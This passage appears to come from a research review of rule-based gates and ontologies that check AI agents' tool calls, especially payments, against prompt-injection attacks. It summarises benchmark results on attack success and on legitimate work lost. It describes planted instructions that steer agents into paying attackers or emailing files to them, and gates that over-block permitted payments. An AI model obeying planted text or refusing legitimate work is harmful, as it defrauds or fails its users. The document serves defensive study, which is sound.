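| OWL: allow only if the reasoner proves the payee is clear | Allow | Block | Block |
| SHACL: every recorded result must be "clear" | Allow | Block | Allow |
| SHACL: the same, with at least one result | Allow | Block | Block |

So choosing SHACL over OWL isn't enough. The rule's author still has to require positive evidence, as with the preconditions in NOMOS.

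SHACL can also miss a payee, because the shape above applies only to things that the data identifies as payees. If the data lists Hallam Paper as a supplier and doesn't state that suppliers are a kind of payee, the validator never checks it and reports no violations. A gate can avoid this by passing the payee directly to the validator, which then checks it against the shape whatever its class.

An OWL reasoner can first derive that Hallam Paper is a blocked party, and a SHACL validator can then check the enlarged set of facts for violations and missing entries. The W3C draft lets a set of shapes declare which kind of inference it needs, and a validator that can't provide it must signal a failure. This is sensible because a validator that skipped the inference would find no sanctions entry for Hallam Paper itself. Neither language can detect that a company register has left out an owner, which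 is the same kind of problem as false or outdated facts.

A company also has to decide who fills the gaps that the validator finds. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a materials science project that gives SHACL's error reports to a language model. In one case, the data didn't name the dataset used to train a model called AlchemBERT. The language model added the missing statement from the original sources, and the next check passed. This is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, but in a payment system, a model that could write "clear" into an empty sanctions field would be supplying the result that the gate is meant to check.

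### What FIBO covers

A firm doesn't have to define "company" and "owner" from scratch, because it can use the Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO), an open-source OWL ontology that gives financial terms a common meaning across computer systems. The EDM Council's *Financial Industry Business Ontology* page divides FIBO's contents into concepts such as "bond", relationships such as "issued by", and attributes such as "maturity date". FIBO also covers legal entities and the ownership, contracts and exposures that connect them, so it has much of the vocabulary needed for the Hallam Paper example.

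An ontology does not appear to supply the gate's rules. The council presents FIBO as a way to describe financial data and doesn't mention permissions for agents. Open Risk Manual's *Financial Industry Business Ontology*, a wiki entry, says FIBO also describes the contractual obligations of financial instruments, but a bond issuer's duty to pay interest doesn't determine whether a particular agent may buy the bond. Tuan and Sanyal make a similar point about enterprise ontologies in general, which were designed to combine data, not to constrain agents.

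A company could therefore take its vocabulary from FIBO and add its own rules as OWL axioms or SHACL shapes. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that uses a language model to turn institutional policies into SHACL, builds on Palmirani and Governatori's argument that SHACL can use severity levels and custom labels to encode obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A label such as "prohibition" does not itself block a payment, so the gate's software would also need instructions for what to do when a payment violates a shape with that label.

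### Studies of answers and test scenarios

Tuan and Sanyal tested whether ontology text improves an agent's answers. They wrote 50 tasks, ten each for financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. The tasks asked about terminology, business metrics, regulation and the viewpoint of particular roles. Three models each attempted every task three times under four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. In one condition, the model received no industry information. In another, it received eight plain paragraphs drawn from the ontology's source documents. In a third, it received the structured ontology as text. The last condition added a language model that scored the answers and flagged weak ones without changing them.

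Claude Sonnet 4's average score across industries was 0.58 out of 1 with no industry information, 0.77 with the ontology and 0.83 with the plain paragraphs. The ontology helped most on Vietnamese banking, where it raised the score from 0.47 to 0.76, but the plain paragraphs raised it to 0.77. For this model, the difference between the ontology and the paragraphs wasn't statistically significant on any of the four measures. On one question about payment card security standards, the score fell from 1 without help to 0.42 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaced the model's existing knowledge.

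The paragraphs were unusually well organised, as Tuan and Sanyal note, so ordinary document search might do worse. Even so, the results give little support to their conclusion that combining symbolic and neural methods is "necessary" for agents in regulated industries. The experiment scored written answers and did not gate any actions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers, including its own, against an answer key drawn from the same ontology that some of the prompts contained. No human experts had checked the scores. Tuan, the first author, built the platform and the materials for the experiment.

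A companion study, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), uses the ontology to write tests for an agent before a company deploys it. Language models generated 1,800 test scenarios each, given either a role and an industry name, a set of user personas, plain text from the ontology, or the structured ontology. Tuan and Sanyal then counted how many of 125 legal and regulatory requirements the scenarios tested, and checked whether the scenarios exposed 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions.

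With Claude Sonnet 4 as the generator, the ontology-based scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements and the persona-based ones covered 33.1%. That difference was statistically significant and also appeared with the two other models. The ontology's lead over a bare role and industry name (about 41%) or plain text (about 45%) could be due to chance. When the researchers ran the scenarios against the faulty agents, the ontology-based ones exposed 40% of the faults, the lowest share of the four types, while the plain-text ones exposed 57%. Tuan and Sanyal consider this result tentative because the other models showed a different pattern, but it gives no reason to expect ontology-based scenarios to expose more faults.

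The study proposes a gate on the agent's deployment, which is a much coarser control than a gate on each payment. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios could be deployed, one that passes less than 80% could not, and a person would decide on those in between. No agent in the study reached 95%. Under the framework, the scenarios must also cover at least 95% of applicable requirements, about twice what the ontology achieved. Even an agent that passes 95% of its tests may make the wrong payment in the other 5%, so a company would still need the payment gate.

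Tuan and Sanyal also report a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. They credit the "simulation gate" with finding the error, but elsewhere they describe that gate as a proposed design, so it isn't clear which software found it. The case does show that the ontology depends on the name matching done before it. If that matching fails, "sanctioned party" never enters the ABox, so the reasoner can't use it.

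Claude Sonnet 4 again judged the results. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements. The paper discloses both facts and acknowledges that this weakens its safeguard against circular results.

### SecureGARD: an ontology that gates tool calls

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts an ontology between the agent and its tools. The software first translates each tool call into a general kind of action, such as "send email", so that the same axioms cover tools with different names. The TBox specifies whether an action requires a state of the world, brings it about, ends it, or reveals whether it holds. The ABox contains only facts that the software has verified during the current task, not the agent's own claims.

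The gate then makes one of three decisions. It forbids an action that goes beyond the user's request or the agent's authority. For any other action, it works out which required states are missing:

missing = required states − verified states

If no evidence is missing, the action is ready and runs. Otherwise, it waits while the agent tries to obtain what is missing. This treats facts as closed-world, since an unverified state counts as missing, even though Xiong and colleagues use an OWL reasoner to check new axioms for contradictions.

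In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to a colleague named Dora. A planted email gives the attacker's address and claims that someone has already verified it. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and the email's claim doesn't count as verification, so the gate holds the action. The agent then finds a different address for Dora in the contact list, and the gate forbids the original call. The gate could handle a changed account number on the Hallam Paper invoice the same way, if an axiom required a verified payee for payments and the agent had a supplier record to consult.

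Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on three sets of tasks with planted instructions, including AgentDojo, and used the benchmarks' own evaluators to decide whether each attack had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SecureGARD reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 27.3% to 0%, though the paper gives no separate figure for the banking tasks. Repeating the test with four random seeds produced no successful attack in 1,908 attempts. The researchers note that this is not an absolute guarantee. They work at universities, and the paper doesn't present SecureGARD as a commercial product.

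SecureGARD's effect on legitimate work varied a good deal. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 67.4% of AgentDojo tasks unprotected and 58.8% under SecureGARD. With attacks present, SecureGARD raised completion from 37.3% to 61.6%, because the attacks diverted the agent less often. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and changing conditions, SecureGARD reduced completion by a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash, from 73.3% to 26.7% even without an attack. A company that often adds new tools should probably expect a drop closer to the one on AgentDyn.

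The ontology's share of the protection is harder to determine because SecureGARD also cleans tool results before the agent reads them. It changed at least one result in 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs, and the agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal in only 38. The gate rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs, and at least one went through in 26. The attacker did not achieve the full goal, as the benchmark defined it, in any of those 26 runs, but a payments department would want to know what the actions did.

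When the researchers switched off the ontology's reasoning about states on AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose only to 0.21% (one run in 477), but the completion rate for legitimate tasks under attack fell by 10.7 percentage points. On this benchmark, the ontology seems to have helped the agent complete its tasks more than it helped stop attacks. The evidence from Agent Security Bench, another of the three benchmarks, is more favourable. The attack success rate there fell from 4.3% with the initial ontology to 0% after the researchers added 24 axioms that the system had derived from AgentDojo training runs.

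Those axioms came partly from GPT-4o, which proposed them before deployment. The software accepted an axiom only if it had support from several independent tasks, contradicted nothing in the ontology, preserved a set of protected conclusions and agreed with separate validation runs. It then froze the TBox, so an attacker can't add a rule to the gate during a task. The four relations don't yet express timing or dependencies across several actions. SecureGARD could require a verified payee for the Hallam Paper payment, but it couldn't detect on its own that the agent had split a £9,800 invoice in two.

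## How much do gates stop in tests, and what legitimate work do they block?

To test a gate, researchers usually plant attacks and count how many achieve the attacker's goal, and run ordinary tasks and count how many the agent still completes. Both counts depend heavily on the tasks, the model and the rules, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

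### Financial agents without a gate

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 31 simulated financial workplaces, including a desk that reviews cross-border transfers and one that assesses insurance claims. In each, the agent has tools and can change a database. The researchers defined 107 vulnerabilities based on real regulatory violations, such as approving a fraudulent application or bypassing an authorisation check. They wrote eight kinds of attack for each vulnerability, 856 in all, and added 107 legitimate requests, for a total of 963 cases. The benchmark scores attacks by what changed in the simulated business, so a bad reply alone does not necessarily count as a failure.

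Ten models ran these cases with their ordinary prompts and no added defence. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max, the most vulnerable model, and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, the least vulnerable. In the payment and settlement scenarios, the rates were 41.1% and 8.9%. The paper's abstract presents the 50.0% figure as evidence that existing defences fail, but that figure comes from agents with no added defence. Most of these models now have successors, so the range is more informative than any single figure.

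These averages understate how often an attacker would succeed if they can try more than once. At least one of the eight attacks worked on 86.0% of the vulnerabilities for Qwen3-Max and on 26.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The lowest share was 20.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yang and colleagues then tested three defences, all language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 61.1% of the attacks but also flagged 29.9% of the legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%). GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12.2% of legitimate requests but caught 22.1% of attacks. All three are LLM judges in the sense used here, and the experiment did not include a gate with fixed rules.

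The paper nevertheless suggests that attacks based on persuasion pose a fundamental challenge to rule-based defences. That is plausible for rules that screen for suspicious wording, but the argument doesn't apply to a rule that compares a payee with an approved list, because the persuasive text isn't an input to that check.

The differences between business areas are more relevant to gates. Insurance was the weakest area for several models, with attacks succeeding 65.2% of the time against Qwen3-Max, while credit was generally safer. Yang and colleagues suggest that credit decisions follow explicit numerical thresholds, whereas insurance staff interpret policies and make exceptions for urgent claims. If so, gates will be easiest to write for credit, where agents already do relatively well, because a lending limit is much simpler to code than a rule for which claims deserve an exception.

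### Bank payments in AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with one 26-billion-parameter model as the agent in every test. The suite has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which make 144 combinations. They ran each combination twice, for 288 attacked runs, and each user task three times without an attack, for 48 ordinary runs.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | User's task completed with no attack |
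|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Delimiters and repetition only change what the model reads, and attacks still succeeded about a third of the time. The tool filter has a model choose which tools to permit, based on the user's request, before work starts. The filter stopped many more attacks but also removed tools that the legitimate task needed.

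NOMOS reached zero because its gate refused every call the agent proposed with the attacker's account or password, which happened in 122 of the 288 attacked runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and the same three rules, the attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 0%. Both zeros exclude payments that the attacker requested to payees already in the account's history, some of which went through.

The 288 runs without a successful attack were not independent, because all of them used the same nine goals and one attack template. If they had been independent, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate would be about 1%, using the standard approximation of three divided by the number of trials. The test provides considerable evidence about attempts to pay a stranger's account, but much less about other kinds of attack.

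The effect on legitimate work is also uncertain. Without an attack, the agent completed 38 of 48 runs undefended and 34 with NOMOS. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. The gate made three refusals in the 48 runs. Two stopped the genuine payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file, and the third stopped a refund that the agent was about to send to the user's own account by mistake. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the gate refused nothing, so chance probably explains it. On these tasks, the rules themselves may account for only about 4 points of the 8-point drop.

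Other kinds of work lost far more legitimate tasks. Under NOMOS, the loss ranged from 5.0 points on travel to as much as 76 points across AgentDojo's four suites. The losses were largest where the agent had to find its targets by reading, so an accounts department that often pays new contractors should expect to lose more than one that mostly pays established suppliers.

The comparison with Progent needs care because Yu and colleagues built NOMOS and wrote the banking policy it compiled, but could test only Progent's automatic version. Progent's public code includes no hand-written policies, so the 26-billion-parameter model that acted as the agent also wrote Progent's rules. They report that Progent's developers reached 0% attack success on AgentDojo with hand-written policies. With automatic policies, the developers reached 1.0% and lost about 3 points of legitimate work. A stronger policy-writing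 model may account for much of the difference between the developers' results and those of Yu and colleagues. In the test by Yu and colleagues, NOMOS's 8.3-point advantage on unattacked tasks was not statistically significant.

### The cost of refusal in FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test of FORGE, using GPT-4o on all four AgentDojo suites. They put each configuration through 97 legitimate tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated the full set five times. They did not report banking separately in their main comparison, so the results combine payments with email, travel and workplace chat.

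In the paper's main comparison, every agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. With that reminder alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks. Adding FORGE's provenance policy, which traces where a destination came from, cut attack success to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. The stricter policy, which prevents an agent from paying an invoice after reading it, cut attack success to 0.6% but task completion to 33.2%.

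The strict policy therefore added almost no security on this benchmark and halved the useful work. AgentDojo's simple tool filter fell between the reminder and the provenance policy, with 3.1% of attacks succeeding and 73.4% of legitimate tasks completed. A company choosing the provenance policy over the filter would give up about 11 percentage points of task completion to stop most of the remaining attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack does, but AgentDojo's score counts every successful attack equally.

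The 0.9% figure overstates what got past the gate. AgentDojo counts one workplace-chat attack as a success if the agent proposes the right sequence of calls, including calls that FORGE refused. After correcting for this, Palumbo and colleagues found 10 successes in 4,745 attacked runs. In all 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which the gate couldn't check because it involved no tool call.

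In these tests, refusals were common in legitimate work, and the agent usually failed to complete the user's task when one occurred. Under the provenance policy, 151 of the 485 unattacked runs (31%) contained at least one refusal, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151. Under the strict policy, it completed the task in 10 of the 287 runs that contained a refusal.

Gates don't always block legitimate work. In FORGE's test on the five-agent drug-safety system, agents without the gate queried a government database 40 times without the required approval in 15 trials. With the gate, unapproved queries fell to zero and the agents still answered all 15 questions correctly. The refusal included instructions for requesting approval, which the agent followed before trying again. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with the gate and 59.4 without it.

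The difference seems to be whether the agent has a permitted way to supply what is missing, much as Hong and colleagues suggested for their airline tasks. A manager can approve a £9,800 invoice, but AgentDojo tasks include nobody who can vouch for a new supplier's account.

### When a gate raises task success

On some tasks, gates have increased how much work agents complete. Most of this evidence comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The agent has a written policy to follow, and the benchmark checks the database at the end. In the airline tasks, a tool can cancel a booking that the policy forbids cancelling. The agent then fails the task because the database is wrong, even though no tool reported an error. A gate that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance.

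Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four small hand-written gates on the 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 29.6% of its runs without the gates and 42.0% with them. A second experiment with 15 new runs of every task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action.

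Stronger models also benefited, though less consistently. Reddy and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this was a single experiment, and the 95% interval for the gain only just excluded zero. Palumbo and colleagues tested the same model on the airline tasks with FORGE and their own translation of the policy, and it rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. The gain is more credible because two separate teams found it. In the FORGE test, Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

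Yu and colleagues counted broken rules as well as completed tasks. They replayed each run through a separate hand-written checker with 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, and looked at every call that changed a record.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
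| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Many of the violations without a gate depend on how the policy's confirmation rule is read. These figures assume that the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail. With the gate, they are 2.6% and 5.3%. The gate reduces violations under either reading, but the checker can find only violations of the rules it encodes.

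The airline tasks also favor gates. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, NOMOS raised its completion rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 changes to bookings across those 250 runs, so at least 89 of the 117 successes involved no change. In many of these tasks, the right answer is to leave the reservation alone, so a gate that blocked everything would score well on them. It would do badly in an accounts department, where most requests are for payments that are owed.

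The retail result is probably a better guide to payments than the more dramatic airline result, because the retail agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it. Violations fell by almost four-fifths, and the drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues tested their own retail gates on eight tasks and found no benefit. Completion went from 62.5% without the gates to 57.8% with them, which could be chance. Most of the gates' checks were redundant because the retail tools already reject many forbidden changes. A coding error in one of them also blocked some corrected attempts. A company whose bank already rejects payments over a daily limit would likewise gain little from repeating that limit in a gate.

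### Which refusals were mistaken

Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's model solution to check whether the gate was right to block it, which a completion rate does not show. Their gate on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their gate on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly, because the model solution included the blocked change.

Both gates were deterministic and ran in the same software, so the difference between them comes entirely from their rules. Removing the baggage gate slightly improved the agent's results. Averaging results across the gates would have hidden this, so a payments team would need to count mistaken refusals separately for each rule.

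Those gates also let a call through if their code crashes. This keeps bugs in the gate from blocking legitimate work, which suits an experiment on task completion. In a payment system, it would reverse the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and a call that should be blocked could get through by crashing the gate.

Yu and colleagues instead took runs in which the undefended agent had completed its task and found 109 calls that NOMOS would have refused. A frontier language model read the full policy and the conversation and judged 57 of those calls to be permitted. In 48 of the 57, the judge and the gate differed over the confirmation rule, because the judge accepted one "yes" for several changes. In another six, the customer had not been authenticated, according to the record, so the gate was right to refuse. In the last three, the gate wrongly refused a cabin upgrade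 that the airline's policy allowed. Most of the disputed refusals therefore reflect a choice about how strict the policy should be.

In the same study, the agent did not complete significantly more work with the NOMOS gate than with a frontier model as the judge, which is a reason not to dismiss LLM judges altogether. The agent completed 47.2% of airline runs when Yu and colleagues used a frontier model as the judge in the system they rebuilt, and 47.6% with NOMOS. When they substituted a smaller local model as the judge, the agent completed the same task five times in a row for only 16.0% of tasks, against 32.0% with the gate.

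### How often rules fire in recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues measured only how often their temporal rules would have fired on past AgentDojo runs. No live agent could respond to a refusal by trying another way, so a rule firing on a legitimate run shows a potential block. A live agent might still have completed some of those tasks.

The banking results on AgentDojo come in two sets that are easy to confuse. The first set tests five general rules together. Each rule requires prior approval for one kind of risky action: deletion, disabling protections, payments, data exports or changes to settings. At least one rule fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and on 79.2% of legitimate runs. AgentDojo gives users no chance to approve anything, so the rules fired on almost any action that looked risky. Because paying bills is a banking agent's main job, a monitor like this would stop most of its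 work.

The second set concerns the payment rule alone:

| Payment rule, applied alone | Successful attacks detected | Legitimate runs on which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Fires only if the payee is absent from earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |

By coincidence, 79.2% is the share of legitimate runs on which the five rules fired, the share of attacks that the simpler payment rule detected, and the share of ordinary tasks that the undefended agent completed in the NOMOS experiment.

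Adding the payee's history made the rule more selective, raising the ratio of its detection rate to its benign firing rate from 1.80 to 2.92. The rule with history is thus about three times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a legitimate run. This is better than firing on every payment, but the ratio is still low for a rule that blocks people's payments.

The history-based rule fired on six of 25 legitimate banking runs, a sample so small that the 95% interval for its firing rate on legitimate runs is 11.5% to 43.4%. The evidence that it improves on the simpler rule is stronger. Across 700 legitimate banking runs from many models, checking the payee's history removed 75 firings. It could not have added any, because the history-based rule fires only where the simpler rule would have fired.

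The detection rates assume that payee records are accurate, but planted text can corrupt those records. The rates also cover only attacks that had already succeeded against GPT-4o, an older model. Another agent might attempt fewer or different bad payments.

### An illustration with 10,000 payments

A firing rate of 24% can sound tolerable next to a detection rate of 70%. It looks different when bad payments are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent proposes 10,000 payments in a month and five of them are bad. A gate holds any payment on which its rule fires, and a person reviews it. With the rates from the history-based rule:

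- bad payments held: 5 × 0.70 = 3.5
- legitimate payments held: 9,995 × 0.24 ≈ 2,399

The gate would hold about 2,400 legitimate payments a month to catch three or four bad ones, and would still let one or two bad ones through. Only about one in 690 held payments would be bad. If each review took three minutes, staff would spend roughly 120 hours a month on legitimate payments. They would also have good reason to expect the next payment to be fine, and might approve it without looking closely.

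Nearly all of this burden comes from the benign firing rate, which is how often the rule fires on legitimate payments. The table below changes only that rate and keeps the same five bad payments and 70% detection.

| Benign firing rate | Legitimate payments held | Legitimate payments held for each bad one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | about 2,400 | about 685 |
| 2% | about 200 | about 57 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 3 |

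Raising detection from 70% to 100% would catch one or two more bad payments and barely lengthen the queue of held payments. For half of the held payments to be bad, the rule could hold only about one in every 2,900 legitimate payments.

The 24% is not a forecast for a real company, because AgentDojo's few banking tasks were not a sample of any company's payments. An established business mostly pays suppliers it has paid before, and a rule about payee history fires only when the payee is new. If one payment in 50 went to a new payee, the middle row of the table would apply, and the company might want someone to verify those 200 accounts anyway.

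The 70% may not apply elsewhere either, because most of the AgentDojo attacks it describes tried to send money to an unfamiliar account. The same rule would miss any payment sent to the right supplier in the wrong amount. A company would have to estimate both rates from its own payment records, for each kind of error it cares about.

The acceptable number of holds also depends on the sums involved. Reviewing 57 payments to stop one fraud is worthwhile if the fraud is for £200,000, but not if it is for £20. A gate could reduce the queue by holding only large payments to new payees, but it would then let small frauds through.

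### Tests with newer models

Better models might make much of this unnecessary if they ignored planted instructions by themselves. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in OpenClaw, an agent that works through a person's files and accounts. The agent ran on a live virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small amount of real money. Sending that money to the attacker was one of five malicious goals.

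Depending on the model, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the benchmark's 169 attacks succeeded, or roughly 18 to 50. Instructions posted in group chats worked against every model. There were 15 group-chat attacks, so they probably account for nearly all of the roughly 18 successes against the most resistant model. This suggests that the model had learned to distrust instructions in emails and documents much more than messages from a stranger in a shared chat. The overall success rate therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark includes.

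Zhao and colleagues then added two defences to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. One filtered the text the model read, and the other checked each tool call and either allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person. Together they stopped every tested attack before the harmful action ran. They also interrupted 1.00% of 899 tool calls from harmless tasks, or about nine calls.

This is the most encouraging combination of figures in any of these tests, but the researchers tailored the defence to their own benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. The harmless calls came from tasks adapted from another benchmark, PinchBench, and the interruption rate was measured per tool call, not per payment. An agent may make ten read or lookup calls for each payment it proposes, so if the interruptions fell mainly on payments, the share of payments held would be much higher than 1%.

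The models in this study have had successors since the spring, and an attack success rate for one generation is little evidence of the rate for the next. A gate refuses a particular call regardless of which model proposed it, as the unchanged NOMOS rules showed with two agents. But the amount of legitimate work that gets done does depend on the model, because a more capable agent may find a permitted alternative where a weaker one gives up or repeats the blocked call.

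### Attackers who adapt to the gate

Most of these tests used attacks set in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the refusals and try again. FORGE's test, for example, used a standard AgentDojo template that was written to persuade a model, without any knowledge of FORGE's rules.

An attack that Yu and colleagues call adaptive succeeded in 34.7% of 144 runs against the undefended agent and in none against NOMOS, which blocked the attacker's call in all 61 runs where the agent proposed it. This attack was weaker than the standard one, which succeeded in 46.5% of runs against the undefended agent, so it is modest evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

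Rewording the planted text should not by itself help an attacker, because the gate checks the recipient regardless of the wording. An attacker who understands the rule would look for a harmful payment that it permits. Benchmarks with fixed goals hardly test this. If the goal is to pay a particular unfamiliar account and the gate blocks all such payments, the attacker has nothing left to try and the score is zero. A more demanding test would let the attacker read the policy and choose any harmful outcome, and would measure the money lost.

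## Which unsafe actions do the rules fail to cover?

Rules often permit a harmful action because nobody thought to forbid it, and adding a rule can fix that. But gates can't prevent some harms, because they can't make an agent do something it has failed to do, and a fixed rule can't judge whether a sentence misleads a customer.

### Duties to act

In computer science, a requirement is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Never pay a sanctioned company" is a safety property because the payment breaks the rule and no later event can undo the violation.

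Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines the idea in terms of traces. A trace is the sequence of actions an agent takes, imagined as going on forever, and a policy P is the set of traces that comply. P is a safety property if, for every trace x that does not comply:

∃n ∀y: x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P

When a sequence of actions violates a safety property, some finite initial part of the sequence already makes compliance impossible, whatever actions follow. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Ray proves a similar result for gates on agents whose actions are irreversible.

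The proof uses the example of a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the agent pays Hallam Paper and sends no confirmation, it never definitely breaks the rule, because the confirmation might still come later. But the gate must allow or block the payment before the money leaves. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and the gate can't recall the money. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

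An agent responsible for reporting a bank's suspicious transactions breaks that duty by doing nothing, so there is no tool call to block. A deadline such as "report within 30 days" doesn't help much. It sets a definite moment of violation, but there is still no action for a gate to refuse. A monitor can warn staff that the deadline is close, but a person or another program has to file the report.

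Companies can turn some duties to act into prohibitions. For example, "confirm each payment afterwards" can become "do not pay until a confirmation exists", which is how NOMOS handles confirmations in its customer-service tests. A gate could also refuse new payments while a report is overdue. That would make the missing report hard to ignore, but it would also delay payments to suppliers unconnected to the report.

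### When a refusal causes the loss

An agent that has a duty to close a losing position often has to do so quickly. Suppose a firm requires its trading agent to sell a $2 million shareholding if the price falls by 5%. If the agent never proposes the sale, the gate can't correct the failure, because it only allows or blocks actions the agent proposes.

If the agent does propose selling the holding, the gate may make matters worse. For example, the firm might limit each order to $500,000 to stop the agent from buying too much. That limit would also block a single order to sell the whole holding, by then worth $1.9 million. If the price fell another 10% while staff dealt with the refusal, the firm would lose a further $190,000, even though the gate had worked as designed. The rule's author could exempt orders that only reduce a position, but would have to think of this beforehand.

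Blocking a payment can also cause harm. If a broker demands more collateral by the end of the day and the gate blocks the transfer because the broker has changed banks, the broker may sell the firm's holdings at whatever price is available.

Ray's theorem leaves these losses out. In the model, a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking is always safe. The paper states that this assumption ignores delays, retries and other side effects. The simplification is reasonable for determining which rules a gate can enforce, but a firm shouldn't take "safe" to mean that a refusal causes no losses.

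Refusals can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks with and without gates that used a language model as the judge, and compared 389 matched runs. With the more lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 22 succeeded only with it. With a much stricter gate, the counts were 34 and 5. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as evidence that blocking one action can lead the agent to a different harmful one. So a company can't work out a gate's effect by counting the bad calls it would have blocked in old logs.

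### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning it never lets a violation happen, and transparent, meaning it never blocks or changes an action in a sequence that complies. A gate with fixed rules can meet both requirements for a safety property if its memory can hold what the rule needs and the facts it uses are correct. Its memory consists of stored values, such as account numbers, and counters, such as the amount paid to each supplier today.

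| Kind of policy | Example | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property with exact facts | No more than a set amount to any recipient in a day | Enforce it every time |
| Safety property that depends on meaning | No personal data in emails to unapproved recipients | Enforce it only as well as something can recognise personal data |
| Duty to act | A confirmation after every payment | Nothing that is both sound and transparent |

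The top row covers many of the rules a payments department would want, including daily caps, a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, and a requirement to authenticate before access.

Ray also asks whether a program can inspect a policy in advance and determine whether it would ever block anything, which would expose rules that do nothing. A program can do this for policies whose counters only go up and are each compared with a fixed number, as in a daily cap. No program can do it in every case if policies may use two counters that go both up and down and can be tested for zero. Ray's proof that some policies are checkable also doesn't cover a rule that the total paid to a contractor must never exceed the total invoiced, because that rule compares two counters with each other. A gate can still enforce such a rule, but the people who write it have less help in finding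 out whether it works.

### How much of a written policy can software check?

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how much of a policy fixed checks can enforce. They went through the policies of three benchmarks sentence by sentence, discarded sentences that were not requirements on the agent, and decided whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed checks |
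|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple methods, mostly checks on the arguments of a tool call. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed more complex methods, either temporal logic or information-flow tracking. This is encouraging for a company that can't afford specialists in formal methods.

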